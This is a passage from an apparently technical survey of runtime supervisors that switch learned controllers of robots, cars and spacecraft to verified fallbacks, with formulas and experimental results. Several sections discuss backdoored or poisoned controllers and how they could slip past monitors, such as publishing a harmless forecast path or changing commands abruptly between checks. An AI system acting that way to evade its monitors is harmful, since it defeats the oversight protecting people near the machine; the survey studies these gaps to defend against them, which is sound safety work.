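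- int(*I*_BCBF) ⊆ *I*_GK, where int means the interior of the set, relative to the states that the barrier function protects. If the filter would leave the learned controller alone throughout a small region around the present state, the learned controller can run for a short time within that region, and the fallback will still work afterwards. This argument does not cover states at the edge of *I*_BCBF.

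They also ran two simulated driving tasks, with five trials of each method. In the first, a robot had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback took the robot to a side pocket to wait. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback moved the car to an empty lane farther across.

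| Task and method | Main controller's commands unchanged | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, backup barrier function | 28.8% | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway, model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway, gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway, backup barrier function | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway, model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Motorway, gatekeeper | 100% | 3.63 ms |

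Only gatekeeper got the robot to the end of the hallway. The other two methods sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the motorway, they made the car change lanes unnecessarily, because they test the fallback's path rather than the clear lane ahead. When Kim and colleagues evaluated gatekeeper's candidate times in parallel, its average computing time fell to 1.30 milliseconds in the hallway and 2.97 on the motorway.

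The main controllers in these tests were hand-written and behaved as the monitor predicted, so the results measure how much useful work the more cautious methods prevent, not how well any of them handles corruption. In the hallway, gatekeeper let the main controller continue for an average of 6 seconds before the latest certified switch. A controller with a planted command to stop would have had plenty of time to leave the robot in the obstacle's path.

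Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on its settings. If *T*_H is short or the candidate times are widely spaced, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### Learning when to switch

Engineers can also train the switching rule itself. Miller and colleagues treat the choice between the two controllers as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the supervisor earns a reward for every step that it leaves the untrusted controller in charge. To make safety come first, they subtract a penalty for entering an unsafe state:

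penalty = *r*_max / (*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*))

Here *r*_max is the largest reward for one step, *n* is the number of states, and *γ* is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They prove that with this penalty the best switching policy is also the best safe policy, as long as its total reward is not negative. If the total reward is negative, no safe policy exists.

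The experiments use the number of steps in a run in place of *n*. For a run of 400 steps with *γ* = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the penalty is about 1,500, while a supervisor that used the untrusted controller forever would earn only 200, so the penalty for a crash always outweighs the reward that comes before it.

| Simulated task | Untrusted controller in charge, reachability rule | Untrusted controller in charge, learned rule |
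|---|---|---|
| One car following another | 12–19% | 54–72% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 20–36% | 48–53% |
| Following a turning vehicle past an obstacle | 76–78% | 49–54% |
| Aircraft avoiding obstacles | 65–66% | 86–89% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 54% | 47% |

The learned rule took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, even for the four aircraft. It was worse than the reachability rule in two of the five tasks, which shows that the training did not find the best policy. The safety proof applies only to the best policy, so it does not cover the learned rule. Miller and colleagues instead chose networks that had been safe in simulation. They then tested the rule in 100 randomised runs of each task and saw no violations, but the true failure rate on each task could still be as high as about 3%.

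The learned rule is poorly suited to a controller with a backdoor. It learns when to trust the controller from the controller's normal behaviour, so it may leave the controller in charge in states from which only normal behaviour leads back to safety.

### A tube around the fallback's path

In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) designed a rule for robots that perform best near their physical limits, such as a racing car about to lose its grip. A model of the plant is least reliable near those limits, so they prove that the fallback can bring the plant back from anywhere inside a tube, rather than proving anything about the main controller's behaviour.

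The tube surrounds a reference path *x*ᵣ(*t*) that the fallback itself could follow, such as a cautious line around a racetrack. The distance *d* from the plant's state to this path uses a matrix *M* that gives some errors more weight than others. In the simplest case, *M* is constant and

*d*² = (*x* − *x*ᵣ)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*ᵣ)

so the tube is like the rover's parking ellipse, except that it moves along the path. More generally, *M* can vary with the state and the time, and *d* is the length of the shortest route between the two states when *M* measures each small step.

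The fallback has to satisfy the condition

*Ṁ* + *A*ᵀ*M* + *MA* ≤ −2*γM*

where *A* describes how a small error changes under the fallback, *Ṁ* is the rate at which *M* changes along its path, and *γ* is a positive rate (not the discount factor). The condition means that any two nearby paths under the fallback approach each other at a rate of at least *γ*. The tube contains the states with *d* ≤ *r*. Designers choose *r* so that all of these states are safe and the fallback's commands stay within the actuator limits.

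If the supervisor switches at time *τ* while the plant is inside the tube, then at every later time *t*

*d*(*t*) ≤ *e*^(−*γ*(*t* − *τ*)) *d*(*τ*)

At a rate of 0.14 per second, for example, the distance at least halves every 5 seconds.

Disturbances weaken this result gradually. If they increase the distance by at most *d̄* per second and *d̄* ≤ *γr*, the plant stays in the tube, because at the edge the fallback reduces the distance at least as fast as the disturbances increase it. The plant eventually settles within *d̄*/*γ* of the reference path. With *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.14 and *d̄* = 0.07, that distance is 0.5, half the radius of the tube.

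A small tube would force the supervisor to take over early, so Berrueta and colleagues also developed a program to enlarge it. The program bends and stretches the tube in small steps, keeping a change only if a check of the whole boundary confirms that the tube still lies within the safe set. In an example with two state variables, the final tube covered 83% of the viability kernel, the largest set that any controller could protect. It was 32% larger than the set protected by a backup barrier function with a 1.25-second horizon.

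### Any time inside the tube will do

To choose the switching time, the monitor forecasts the plant's path under the main controller and finds *τ*_exit, the first time this path would leave the tube. If the forecast is right, the supervisor can safely switch at any *τ* between now and *τ*_exit. Within that range, an optimisation program looks for a smooth handover by minimising a cost with three parts:

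- the squared distance from the reference path at the switch, so that recovery starts from a good position,
- the difference between the squared distance after a short period under the fallback and after the same period under the main controller, so that the switch comes when the fallback helps most,
- the sudden change in the commands.

The first two parts use half the squared distance, which Berrueta and colleagues call the recovery energy. They call the difference between its rates of change under the two controllers the contraction insertion gradient. When this gradient is negative, the fallback is doing better than the main controller. It can be briefly positive, for example if a car would have to swing further out before turning back, and then it may be better to wait.

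Safety depends only on switching at a time in the permitted range. If the program stops before it finds the best time, the handover may be rougher, but the fallback can still recover. In the two-variable example, the program chose to switch after 0.70 seconds, although it could have waited until 1.71 seconds.

Unlike gatekeeper, this rule requires the whole forecast path before the switch to stay inside the tube, so the supervisor never waits to switch until the plant has left the tube and come back. At the railway track, it would therefore brake while the rover could still stop short of the rails.

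### What if the forecast is wrong?

Berrueta and colleagues say that the guarantee does not depend on an accurate forecast, because the monitor keeps checking the measured state. It lets the main controller continue until the next check, *h* seconds later, only if

*E*_max − *V* − *hV̇* − ½*Lh*² ≥ 0

where *V* is the recovery energy, *E*_max is its value at the edge of the tube, *V̇* is its present rate of change under the main controller, and *L* limits how quickly that rate can change. If *E*_max = 0.5, *V* = 0.3, *V̇* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, for example, the main controller may continue for 0.46 seconds.

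However, this test still assumes that the main controller's command won't change abruptly between checks. If a backdoor suddenly changes the throttle, *V̇* can jump, and no finite *L* allows for that. Suppose the parking rover coasts across its spot at 0.8 metres per second. If it keeps coasting for a tenth of a second, xᵀPx will be 0.86, which is inside the ellipse. If the controller instead switches to full throttle just after the check, xᵀPx will reach 1.08, which is outside it. To cover this case, designers would have to replace *V̇* with the fastest rise that any permitted command could cause, or hold the checked command until the next check.

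### Trials with a quadrotor and a racing car

Berrueta and colleagues first tested the rule in 20 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, with half-widths between 0.66 and 0.80 metres. The main controller followed the fastest route around an imaginary ball of radius 0.30 metres, so its plan always left too little room for the obstacle. The fallback followed a wider route that allowed for the full 0.80 metres. Before the flights, a program checked the 20 tubes by dividing them into more than 350,000 cells.

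| Method | Successful flights | Average time to goal | Average path length | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Backup barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.40 m | 0.23 m |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.34 m | 0.15 m |

The recovery tube was faster in every pair of flights, by an average of 22.5%. The ordinary barrier function failed to prevent collisions because Berrueta and colleagues had set it to avoid only the 0.30-metre ball. Any of these methods would probably have failed with the same wrong safe set.

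In 7 of the 20 flights, the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch. The supervisor switched there instead, and the quadrotor recovered each time. These flights are good evidence for checking the measured state as well as the forecast. The quadrotor stayed in the tube under gusts that exceeded the limit in the disturbance proof, so the proof does not guarantee that result.

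The team then ran the method on a full-size IndyNXT racing car at the Putnam Park Road Course. The car drove in the rain for 30 minutes at up to 20 metres per second. The main controller followed an aggressive racing line, and the fallback a more cautious one. The tube used only the car's sideways distance *e* from the cautious line, in metres, and the rate *ė* at which that distance changed:

0.5*e*² + 1.5*ė*² ≤ 1

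This allows an error of up to 1.41 metres if the error is constant, or one changing at up to 0.82 metres per second as the car crosses the line.

Both controllers predicted the car's path for the next 5 seconds and updated their predictions about ten times a second. The supervisor allowed half a second for the changeover. In one corner, the monitor forecast that after 1.68 seconds a switch would no longer bring the car back into the tube in time. It scheduled the switch to happen after 0.75 seconds, 0.93 seconds before that limit.

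The supervisor made eight such recoveries. The sum of the error in metres and its rate in metres per second was 0.25 to 0.80 just before the switches and less than 0.09 after recovery. The median sum fell from 0.38 to 0.04. At a sum of 0.38, the left side of the tube condition is at most 0.22, so at least half of the recoveries began far from the edge of the tube. The paper reports no runs without the supervisor, so the trial does not show whether the car would otherwise have left the track.

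To run fast enough, the car's computer approximated the full method, including by using a simpler estimate of how the switch would affect the error. Berrueta and colleagues argue that these approximations reduce the safety margin or make the switching time less than ideal, but that recovery is still guaranteed as long as the proof's conditions hold. They did not independently check those conditions during the drive.

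The arrangement on the car would be a poor defence against a corrupted controller. The monitor read the path that the main controller published instead of predicting it independently, so a corrupted controller could publish a harmless path and drive a different one. The supervisor also acted only after successive updates forecast a violation at a consistent place, which filters out false alarms but delays the response to a sudden manoeuvre. To guard against corruption, the supervisor would need to make its own worst-case forecast from the car's measured state and leave enough room for the half-second changeover.

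## Must the corruption be detected before the supervisor acts?

The supervisor does not have to detect the corruption before it acts. A monitor that compares the plant's state with the trigger set can take over without determining whether the learned controller is corrupted, faulty or only performing poorly. This is a state trigger, which fires when the plant gets close to danger. A detection trigger fires when the controller or its data look abnormal, which may happen long before the plant is in danger, or never. A clock trigger restarts or replaces the controller at fixed intervals, whether or not anything is wrong.

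Suppose the slow rover, which can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, is moving at 2 metres per second, 20 metres from the wall. A backdoor then makes its controller command full throttle.

| Trigger | Takeover after | Speed at takeover | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, with an alarm after 1 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 m/s | stops 13.0 m from the wall |
| State, checked ten times a second | 2.6 s | 4.6 m/s | stops 0.8 m from the wall |
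| Clock, with the next restart due in 4 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 m/s | hits the wall at 5.3 m/s |

The detector gives by far the best result here, but only if it raises the alarm. The state trigger works even if nobody discovers the backdoor.

### Why the delay before an alarm is random

A detector compares the behavior of the controller or the plant with its normal behavior. Because measurements are noisy, one odd value is weak evidence, and the detector has to collect more over several cycles. How long this takes depends on the noise and how conspicuous the attack is, so the detection delay is a random variable.

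Suppose a detector computes ten independent scores a second. In normal operation the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to 2.

| Alarm when the score exceeds | False alarms per day | Average detection delay | Chance of no alarm within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,166 | 0.6 s | 18% |
| 4 | 27 | 4.4 s | 79% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 74 s | 99% |

Averaging the last nine scores improves the detector. If it raises an alarm when the average exceeds 1.67, it still gives only about one false alarm in four days, and it catches at least 84% of attacks within 0.9 seconds. But for the rover moving at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from an obstacle, the supervisor had to take over within 0.30 seconds. A detector that needs nine measurements is therefore useful only if the attack starts farther from the obstacle.

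If the takeover depends on the detector alone, a missed attack can drive the plant out of the safe set, and an attacker can try to cause such misses. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, mentions research on hidden attacks that detectors can never catch.

False alarms weaken the guarantee less. If the plant is in the recoverable set, an unnecessary switch to the fallback is safe and loses only working time. This no longer holds if the alarm only sets the command to zero, because a plant that drifts away by itself then has no controller.

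### When did the attack begin?

A supervisor that can measure the plant's present state can take over without the history of the attack, but restoring the normal controller often requires that history. Lu and colleagues describe methods that keep recent measurements in a sliding window. After an alarm, the software starts from the last trusted state and uses a model of the plant to calculate the present state.

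Suppose an attack on the rover's measurements begins at 8 seconds and the alarm comes at 10. If the software goes back only to 9 seconds, it starts from false data. If it goes back to 4 seconds to be safe, errors in the model have longer to grow. An unnoticed slope that adds 0.1 metres per second squared would throw off the calculated position by 1.8 metres after 6 seconds, but only 0.2 metres after 2. The window also has to reach back further than the longest detection delay.

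Lu and colleagues mention one method that estimates the start time with an attention mechanism, a part of a neural network that learns which moments in a sequence matter most. They also describe recovery controllers that, once the present state is known, search for commands that keep every predicted state in the safe set and bring the plant to a target set by a fixed time.

A backdoor planted during training has already corrupted the network's weights when the machine starts work, so going back a few seconds doesn't remove it. Engineers need a version of the network from before the poisoning, or they have to find the poisoned data and retrain without it. That could take days, so the fallback must be able to take over before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

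### Watching for unusual actions

Some recent defences look for backdoors in the controller's behaviour while it runs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, start from the observation that a backdoor tends to change how often a controller chooses each action, even when the trigger is absent. Their detector records the average probability *μ* of each action in clean runs and its standard deviation *σ*. During operation it adds up, over all actions,

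½((*p* − *μ*)/*σ*)²

where *p* is the action's present probability. If a controller normally brakes with a probability of 0.10, give or take 0.05, and now does so with a probability of 0.30, braking alone adds 8 to the score.

The detector's threshold is the score that 5% of clean steps exceed. The defence intervenes only after five consecutive steps score above this threshold. It then has a 50% chance at each step of replacing the controller's action with the most common action at that step in clean runs.

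Yu and colleagues tested this on Atari games, on contests between simulated fighters and runners, and on teams of cooperating agents.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, points | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Pong, points | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Seaquest, points | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, wins | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
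| Team trained with QMIX, wins | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

On the Atari games, the area under the detection curve was above 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored run had a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. The defence also takes little time. Calibration took 19 minutes, and running 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes with the defence and 13.75 without it. SHINE, an earlier method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the controller, took 6.75 hours in total.

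These are good results for games, but the timing would be a problem on a fast machine. At ten cycles a second, five consecutive detections take about half a second, and even then the defence has a one in eight chance of leaving the next three actions unchanged. Shortening the wait would increase false alarms. If clean scores were independent, five in a row would exceed the threshold by chance about once every four days. Scores from neighbouring moments are usually similar, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than that.

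The replacement action is also a weak fallback for a physical machine, because it depends on the time, not the state. If a rover usually turns left after 12 seconds, the defence may turn it left at that moment even if a wall is now on that side. Yu and colleagues say the method may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they leave to future work attackers who deliberately keep the score low.

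### Searching for the trigger beforehand

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the detection delay by looking for triggers before the controller starts work. It treats the search as a planning problem. In a simulator, a program acts as an opponent and looks for sequences of movements that make the controller fail. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and mostly explores variations of the most damaging ones. The program needs to observe the controller's behaviour but doesn't need access to its weights.

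They tested it on simulated humanoid and four-legged "ant" robots racing an opponent, and on a mobile network in which a backdoor could disrupt connections. Each attempt to find a working trigger could use up to 1,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the proportion of attempts that found at least one. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second controller to provoke failures.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
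|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Network, trigger works with medium frequency | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The program found no triggers in controllers without a backdoor. But finding one trigger doesn't rule out others, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare ones.

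During operation, the defence checks whether the opponent's latest movement resembles part of a known trigger. If it does, the defence simulates alternatives to the controller's next action and chooses the one with the best predicted result. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a controller without a backdoor. The ant won 31.3% of its races, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse. In the network, data rates stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the normal 12.1.

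Each new decision took 50 simulation steps in the network and an average of 26 milliseconds. The humanoid and the ant needed 2,000 steps per decision, but Chen and colleagues do not report how long these took. A supervisor on a real robot would have to finish these simulations within its control cycle. It would also need an accurate enough simulator, although the short planning horizon should make the method less sensitive to simulator errors.

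### When should a learner hand over?

A controller may also need to hand over because a situation is unfamiliar, even if nobody has tampered with the controller. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a controller that learns from an expert in one environment and then works in another, where the same commands can have different effects. It sees the expert's states and commands in the first environment, but only the states the expert passed through in the second, as in dashcam footage that doesn't show how far the driver turned the wheel.

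Usually, many policies fit the demonstrations equally well. The algorithm SeqRejectron puts one of them in control and uses a small group of the others as validators. It stops at the first state where any validator would choose a different command.

Choosing validators is difficult because the program does not know which policy matches the expert. Suppose it draws 20 validators at random, then one more policy from the same pool to stand in for the expert. All 21 are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driver, so the stand-in disagrees before all 20 validators in at most one run in 21. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this argument from a random stand-in to any expert in the pool. The number of validators needed depends on the accepted error, not on the length of the run or the number of policies.

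With equally many recordings from both environments, the rate of unnecessary stops in the familiar environment and the learner's extra loss before it stops in the new one both shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings. Halving them therefore takes about four times as many recordings. This result is for policies that always choose the same command in the same state. For policies that choose at random, the validators add up small differences in probability and stop when the total passes a limit.

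A learner could do as well as the expert until the handover, yet leave the car where even the expert can't prevent a crash. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole run, including the part the expert drives after the handover, which limits such crashes on average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, an extra cost of at most 0.01 allows up to one more crash per hundred runs than if the expert had driven throughout.

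The method detects unfamiliarity better than corruption. If an attacker has poisoned the demonstrations, every policy in the pool fits the poisoned commands. The validators may then agree on a harmful command, and the learner will continue.

### Keeping an escape plan until the alarm

Detection is more useful when the machine can still reach a safe state after the alarm is raised. Fallback-safe predictive control arranges this in advance. In ordinary predictive control, software plans a sequence of commands for the next few seconds, sends the first one to the actuators and plans again in the next cycle. The fallback-safe version makes two plans. One is for carrying out the task and relies on a learned component, such as a network that estimates distances from camera images. The other leads to a safe state without using that component.

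Both plans have to begin with the same command, so whichever plan the machine follows next, it can still switch to the escape plan one cycle later. A monitor watches the learned component and triggers that switch when it raises an alarm.

Suppose the slow rover's camera network is normally accurate to within 0.3 metres. The rover needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so the planner keeps it at least 2.3 metres from the wall by the camera's estimate, plus a margin for the takeover delay. If there is an alarm, the rover brakes, which it can do without the camera. If the network's error grows to 0.5 metres and there is no alarm, the rover could start braking 1.8 metres from the wall and hit it at about 0.6 metres per second.

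The guarantee therefore depends on how often the monitor misses an error that is too large. To limit these misses, engineers can use a technique called conformal prediction. They collect 99 cases in which the error exceeded 0.3 metres and record the monitor's score in each. If they set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the chance of missing the next such case is at most 5%. Using the lowest score instead reduces the limit to 1% but causes more false alarms.

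These limits hold only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 examples, and an attacker can choose an image unlike any of them. The method also requires a trustworthy planner. If a learned controller proposes the commands, the planner has to reject any that would close off the escape route, as the monitor in Black-Box Simplex does.

### How long can a machine go between restarts?

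Restarting a computer clears its memory and reloads its software, ideally from storage that an attacker cannot write to. This can remove an intruder that no detector has found, as long as the plant survives until the restart is complete.

*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) puts several such designs into one model. In one, BFT++, several controllers run in parallel, and engineers vary their software so that an attack crashes them instead of giving the attacker control. In practice, the crash comes within two control cycles. A backup controller receives its inputs later than the others, so the malicious input can be discarded before it reaches the backup. The system then restores the crashed controllers from the backup.

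The plant has to tolerate both the time until the crash and the time needed to restore control, and how long it can do so depends on its state. One example is the plant whose deviation from its target grows by 8% per step, with a recoverable radius of 1 and commands of at most 0.05. Suppose an attacker pushes it outwards for two steps, and it then receives no command until control returns. Control must then return within 29 steps if the plant started on target, but within 4 if it started halfway to the edge of the recoverable region.

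A backdoored network does not crash when its trigger appears, because it is running exactly as its weights dictate. For attacks that cause no crash, Niu and colleagues include designs that restart on a timer. The timer has to allow for an attack that begins immediately after the previous restart. If the learned controller runs for *N* steps and the restart takes *R* steps, a plant that starts on target ends up at a deviation of at most

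0.625(1.08ᴺ − 1) × 1.08ᴿ

This must not exceed 1. The formula assumes that the actuator receives a zero command during the restart. If the actuator instead holds the attacker's last command, *N* + *R* must be at most 12.

| Restart time in steps | Longest run, command zero during restart | Longest run, last command held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 steps | 12 steps |
| 5 | 9 steps | 7 steps |
| 10 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
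| 20 | 3 steps | none |

Something has to bring the plant back to its target before the learned controller may run for that long again. After a 9-step run and a 5-step restart, the deviation could be 0.92. A fallback with commands of up to 0.1 would need 18 steps to remove it, so in the worst case the learned controller runs for only 9 of every 32 steps.

A supervisor that measures the state can choose the interval more flexibly. Lu and colleagues describe a restart-based version of Simplex that calculates secure execution intervals, during which the plant cannot leave its stable set whatever an attacker does. The supervisor schedules restarts within these intervals. On the plant above, with a 5-step restart, a deviation of 0.3 would let the learned controller run for 4 steps instead of 9.

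Niu and colleagues also let designers accept limited excursions outside the recommended operating range. They assign a penalty to the time spent outside it or the distance from it, and require the total during each attack cycle to stay within a budget. A budget of zero gives the strict containment required here. A larger budget might suit a motor that can run slightly too hot for a few seconds, but not a rover near a wall.

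### Taking turns between restarts

In *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection for Resiliency of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) rotate control of a machine among *n* controllers. If a restart takes *t*ᵣ seconds, each controller works for *t*ᵣ/(*n* − 1) seconds, then restarts while the others take their turns. With a one-second restart and 11 controllers, each turn lasts 0.1 seconds. An anomaly detector can set the command to zero before a turn ends, but the rotation continues even if the detector misses the attack.

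Their analysis uses a number that works like the energy of the plant's deviation. Under proper control it falls at a rate of at least *λ*, apart from the effect of disturbances. Under attack or without a command it can rise at a rate of up to *λ*ₐ. With a single controller, a fixed time *t*ₐ until the attack succeeds and a fixed detection delay *t*_d, the deviation stays bounded if

*t*_d < (*λ*/*λ*ₐ)*t*ₐ − *t*ᵣ − *t*_c

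where *t*_c is the time the system needs to authenticate a restarted controller. In their first example, *λ* is 0.18, *λ*ₐ is 1.125, a restart takes 1 second and authentication takes 0.01. Even with instant detection, the attacker would have to need more than 6.3 seconds to gain control. When the times are random, the corresponding condition is an average over their distributions.

Rotation removes the restart time from this sum. In simulation, the example's state grew without bound with one controller and stayed bounded with 11. The detector helped with one and with four controllers but made little difference with 11. The theorem requires a certain average to be below 1. Fu and colleagues give this average as approximately 1 for 11 controllers, so the evidence for that case comes mainly from the simulation, which they ran ten times.

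Adding controllers does not always help, because each must be authenticated at the start of its turn. In a second simulation, six controllers brought a grid-connected generator to its operating point. Each turn lasted 0.07 seconds, and authentication took 0.05 seconds of it. With eight controllers, authentication would have filled the entire turn.

The result concerns averages, so it does not guarantee containment. A plant can leave the safe set in some runs even if its average deviation stays bounded. Fu and colleagues don't model false alarms explicitly, arguing that they have the same effect as a higher attack rate. This argument is reassuring only if the plant can tolerate the combined rate of attacks and false alarms.

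Restarting a learned controller reloads the same weights, including any backdoor. In Fu and colleagues' theory, a controller that is already compromised when it starts counts as an attack that takes no time. The rotation in their first example could tolerate only one such controller out of 11, so it would not help if all 11 were trained on the same poisoned data. A clock trigger protects against a poisoned network only if it hands over to a controller with a different origin, such as the fallback.

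### Using the triggers together

A supervisor can take over as soon as any of its triggers fires. If the fallback works from every recoverable state, adding a detector as another trigger cannot weaken the state trigger's guarantee. Requiring the detector to fire as well before a takeover would weaken it, because the state trigger could not cause a takeover during an attack the detector missed. A scheduled restart must also preserve the guarantee, either by leaving the monitor and fallback running or by beginning only when the plant can survive without them.

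An alarm need not lead to an immediate takeover. Suppose the backdoor opens the slow rover's throttle 20 metres from the wall, and the alarm 1 second later only makes the supervisor halve the throttle limit. The state trigger then takes over after 3.4 seconds, instead of the 2.6 seconds it would take if the detector never raised an alarm. This gives the detector another 0.8 seconds to confirm or withdraw its alarm. Full braking from the point of takeover stops the rover about 4 centimetres from the wall.

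## What does taking over too early cost, and when should control be returned?

An early takeover is safe if the fallback works, but the machine usually works more slowly, a controller that is still learning gets less useful experience, and a controller that was about to recover from a fault loses the chance to do so. These drawbacks grow the longer the fallback stays in charge, so a supervisor also needs a rule for handing control back. That rule has to be safe even if the learned controller is still as corrupted as it was before the takeover.

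### Lost time

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots with built-in supervisors and measures how much the supervisor slows a drone on a short course. With only the fast, unverified controller, the drone took an average of 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with only the verified fallback and 14 seconds with a supervisor switching between the two.

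The time a supervisor loses depends partly on how cautiously engineers compute the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a method that does most of the computing in advance and adapts the result to the situation while the machine runs. The method was safe in simulation, but the physical machine moved in ways the model left out, so the designers had to add a margin by adjusting how far ahead the monitor looked. Some early takeovers therefore happen because the model is imperfect.

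### Lost lessons

If the controller keeps learning while it works, each takeover also removes information about the action the controller proposed. Suppose the slow rover's controller proposes full throttle near the wall, and the supervisor brakes instead. The rover stops, and the learning program records the reward for stopping. It would have recorded the same reward if the controller had proposed half throttle, so the recorded rewards don't show which proposal was worse.

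Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that the command sent to the actuators during a takeover does not depend on the learned controller, so no gradient reaches it. Gradients are the calculated directions in which training should change the controller's weights. The sudden change from one controller to the other also makes it harder for the program to estimate future rewards near the boundary.

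One test of this effect used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback always steered the cart towards position 0, while the learned controller had to reach a target at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With ordinary switching, takeovers became rarer at first. But for the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, which conflicted with the fallback, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the errors in the reward estimates rose sharply.

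Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers:

command = (1 − *λ*) × learned command + *λ* × fallback command

The weight *λ* depends on the normalised safety margin *m*, which is 1 well inside the recoverable set and 0 at the takeover boundary:

*λ* = (e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (e^*p* − 1)

The learning program sets *p* between 1 and 25. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback contributes 38% of the command if *p* is 1, 8% if *p* is 5 and almost nothing if *p* is 25. At the boundary, *λ* is 1 for every *p*, so the fallback is fully in control.

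Blending the two commands need not weaken containment. If the actuators can carry out both commands, they can also carry out a mixture of them, and the containment proof already covers any command from the learned controller that the actuators can carry out. The proof still depends on the full takeover coming early enough. A corrupted reward could raise *p* and so delay the gentle part of the intervention, but it could not move the boundary.

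Cao and colleagues also trained a controller on a real cart-pole in three runs. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, chose commands 50 times a second. The controller improved while relying less and less on the fallback.

### How much margin is too much?

AutoSafe and ordinary switching use the same ellipsoid-based monitor, which gives the fallback full control when 1 − xᵀPx falls to a chosen margin. A margin of 0 uses the whole ellipsoid, and a margin of 1 leaves the fallback permanently in charge. Between these extremes, the same margin removes a larger share of the ellipsoid's volume when the plant has more state variables. A margin of 0.5 shrinks every dimension to 71% of its original length, which leaves 25% of the volume for the cart-pole's four variables but only 1.6% for the quadrotor's twelve.

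The table gives the average return (the total reward in a run, where higher is better), with the average number of safety violations in brackets. Each figure averages five training runs in simulation.

| Margin | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadrotor, switching | Four-legged robot, AutoSafe | Four-legged robot, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 (1.0) | 143 (53.6) | 3,485 (1.0) | 1,559 (1.4) |
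| 0.25 | 564 (0.2) | 14 (30.4) | 2,550 (0.6) | 2,073 (0.6) |
| 0.5 | 741 (0) | 18 (50.0) | 2,015 (0) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| 0.75 | 694 (0) | 23 (0) | 1,479 (0) | 1,969 (0) |
| 1 | 10 (0) | 11 (0) | 1,417 (0) | 1,417 (0) |

For the four-legged robot with AutoSafe, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 eliminated the last violations but reduced the return by 42%. An earlier takeover does not always reduce performance, however. The quadrotor did better with a moderate margin than with none, and with ordinary switching on the cart-pole, returns rose from 385 to 431 as the margin grew from 0 to 0.75. This may be because a controller learns more steadily when it spends less time near the boundary.

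Five runs are few, and the results varied a lot. With no margin, the standard deviation of the four-legged robot's return was 986. The quadrotor averaged 50.0 violations at a margin of 0.5, up from 30.4, but the standard deviation was larger than the average, so the rise probably means little.

The paper's main comparison reports no violations for AutoSafe on either robot. Those figures match the results for a margin of 0.5, but an appendix gives the default margin as 0. At 0, both robots had some violations, as expected given the takeover delay.

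### Waiting for a controller that is recovering

A controller that adapts to faults may look dangerous while it is adapting. If one of a spacecraft's actuators starts pushing in the opposite direction, for example, the controller first turns the craft the wrong way, then identifies the fault and corrects the turn. A latching supervisor, which keeps the fallback in charge once it has taken over, would stop the controller from adapting at the first wrong turn.

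Shojaei (2026) found in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* that such a supervisor can suppress a capable controller. In tests on a simulated spacecraft, the adaptive controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4% of those that changed its strength, when the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none. If the fallback were a controller of that kind, an early takeover would not only reduce performance but also leave the spacecraft unable to recover from these faults.

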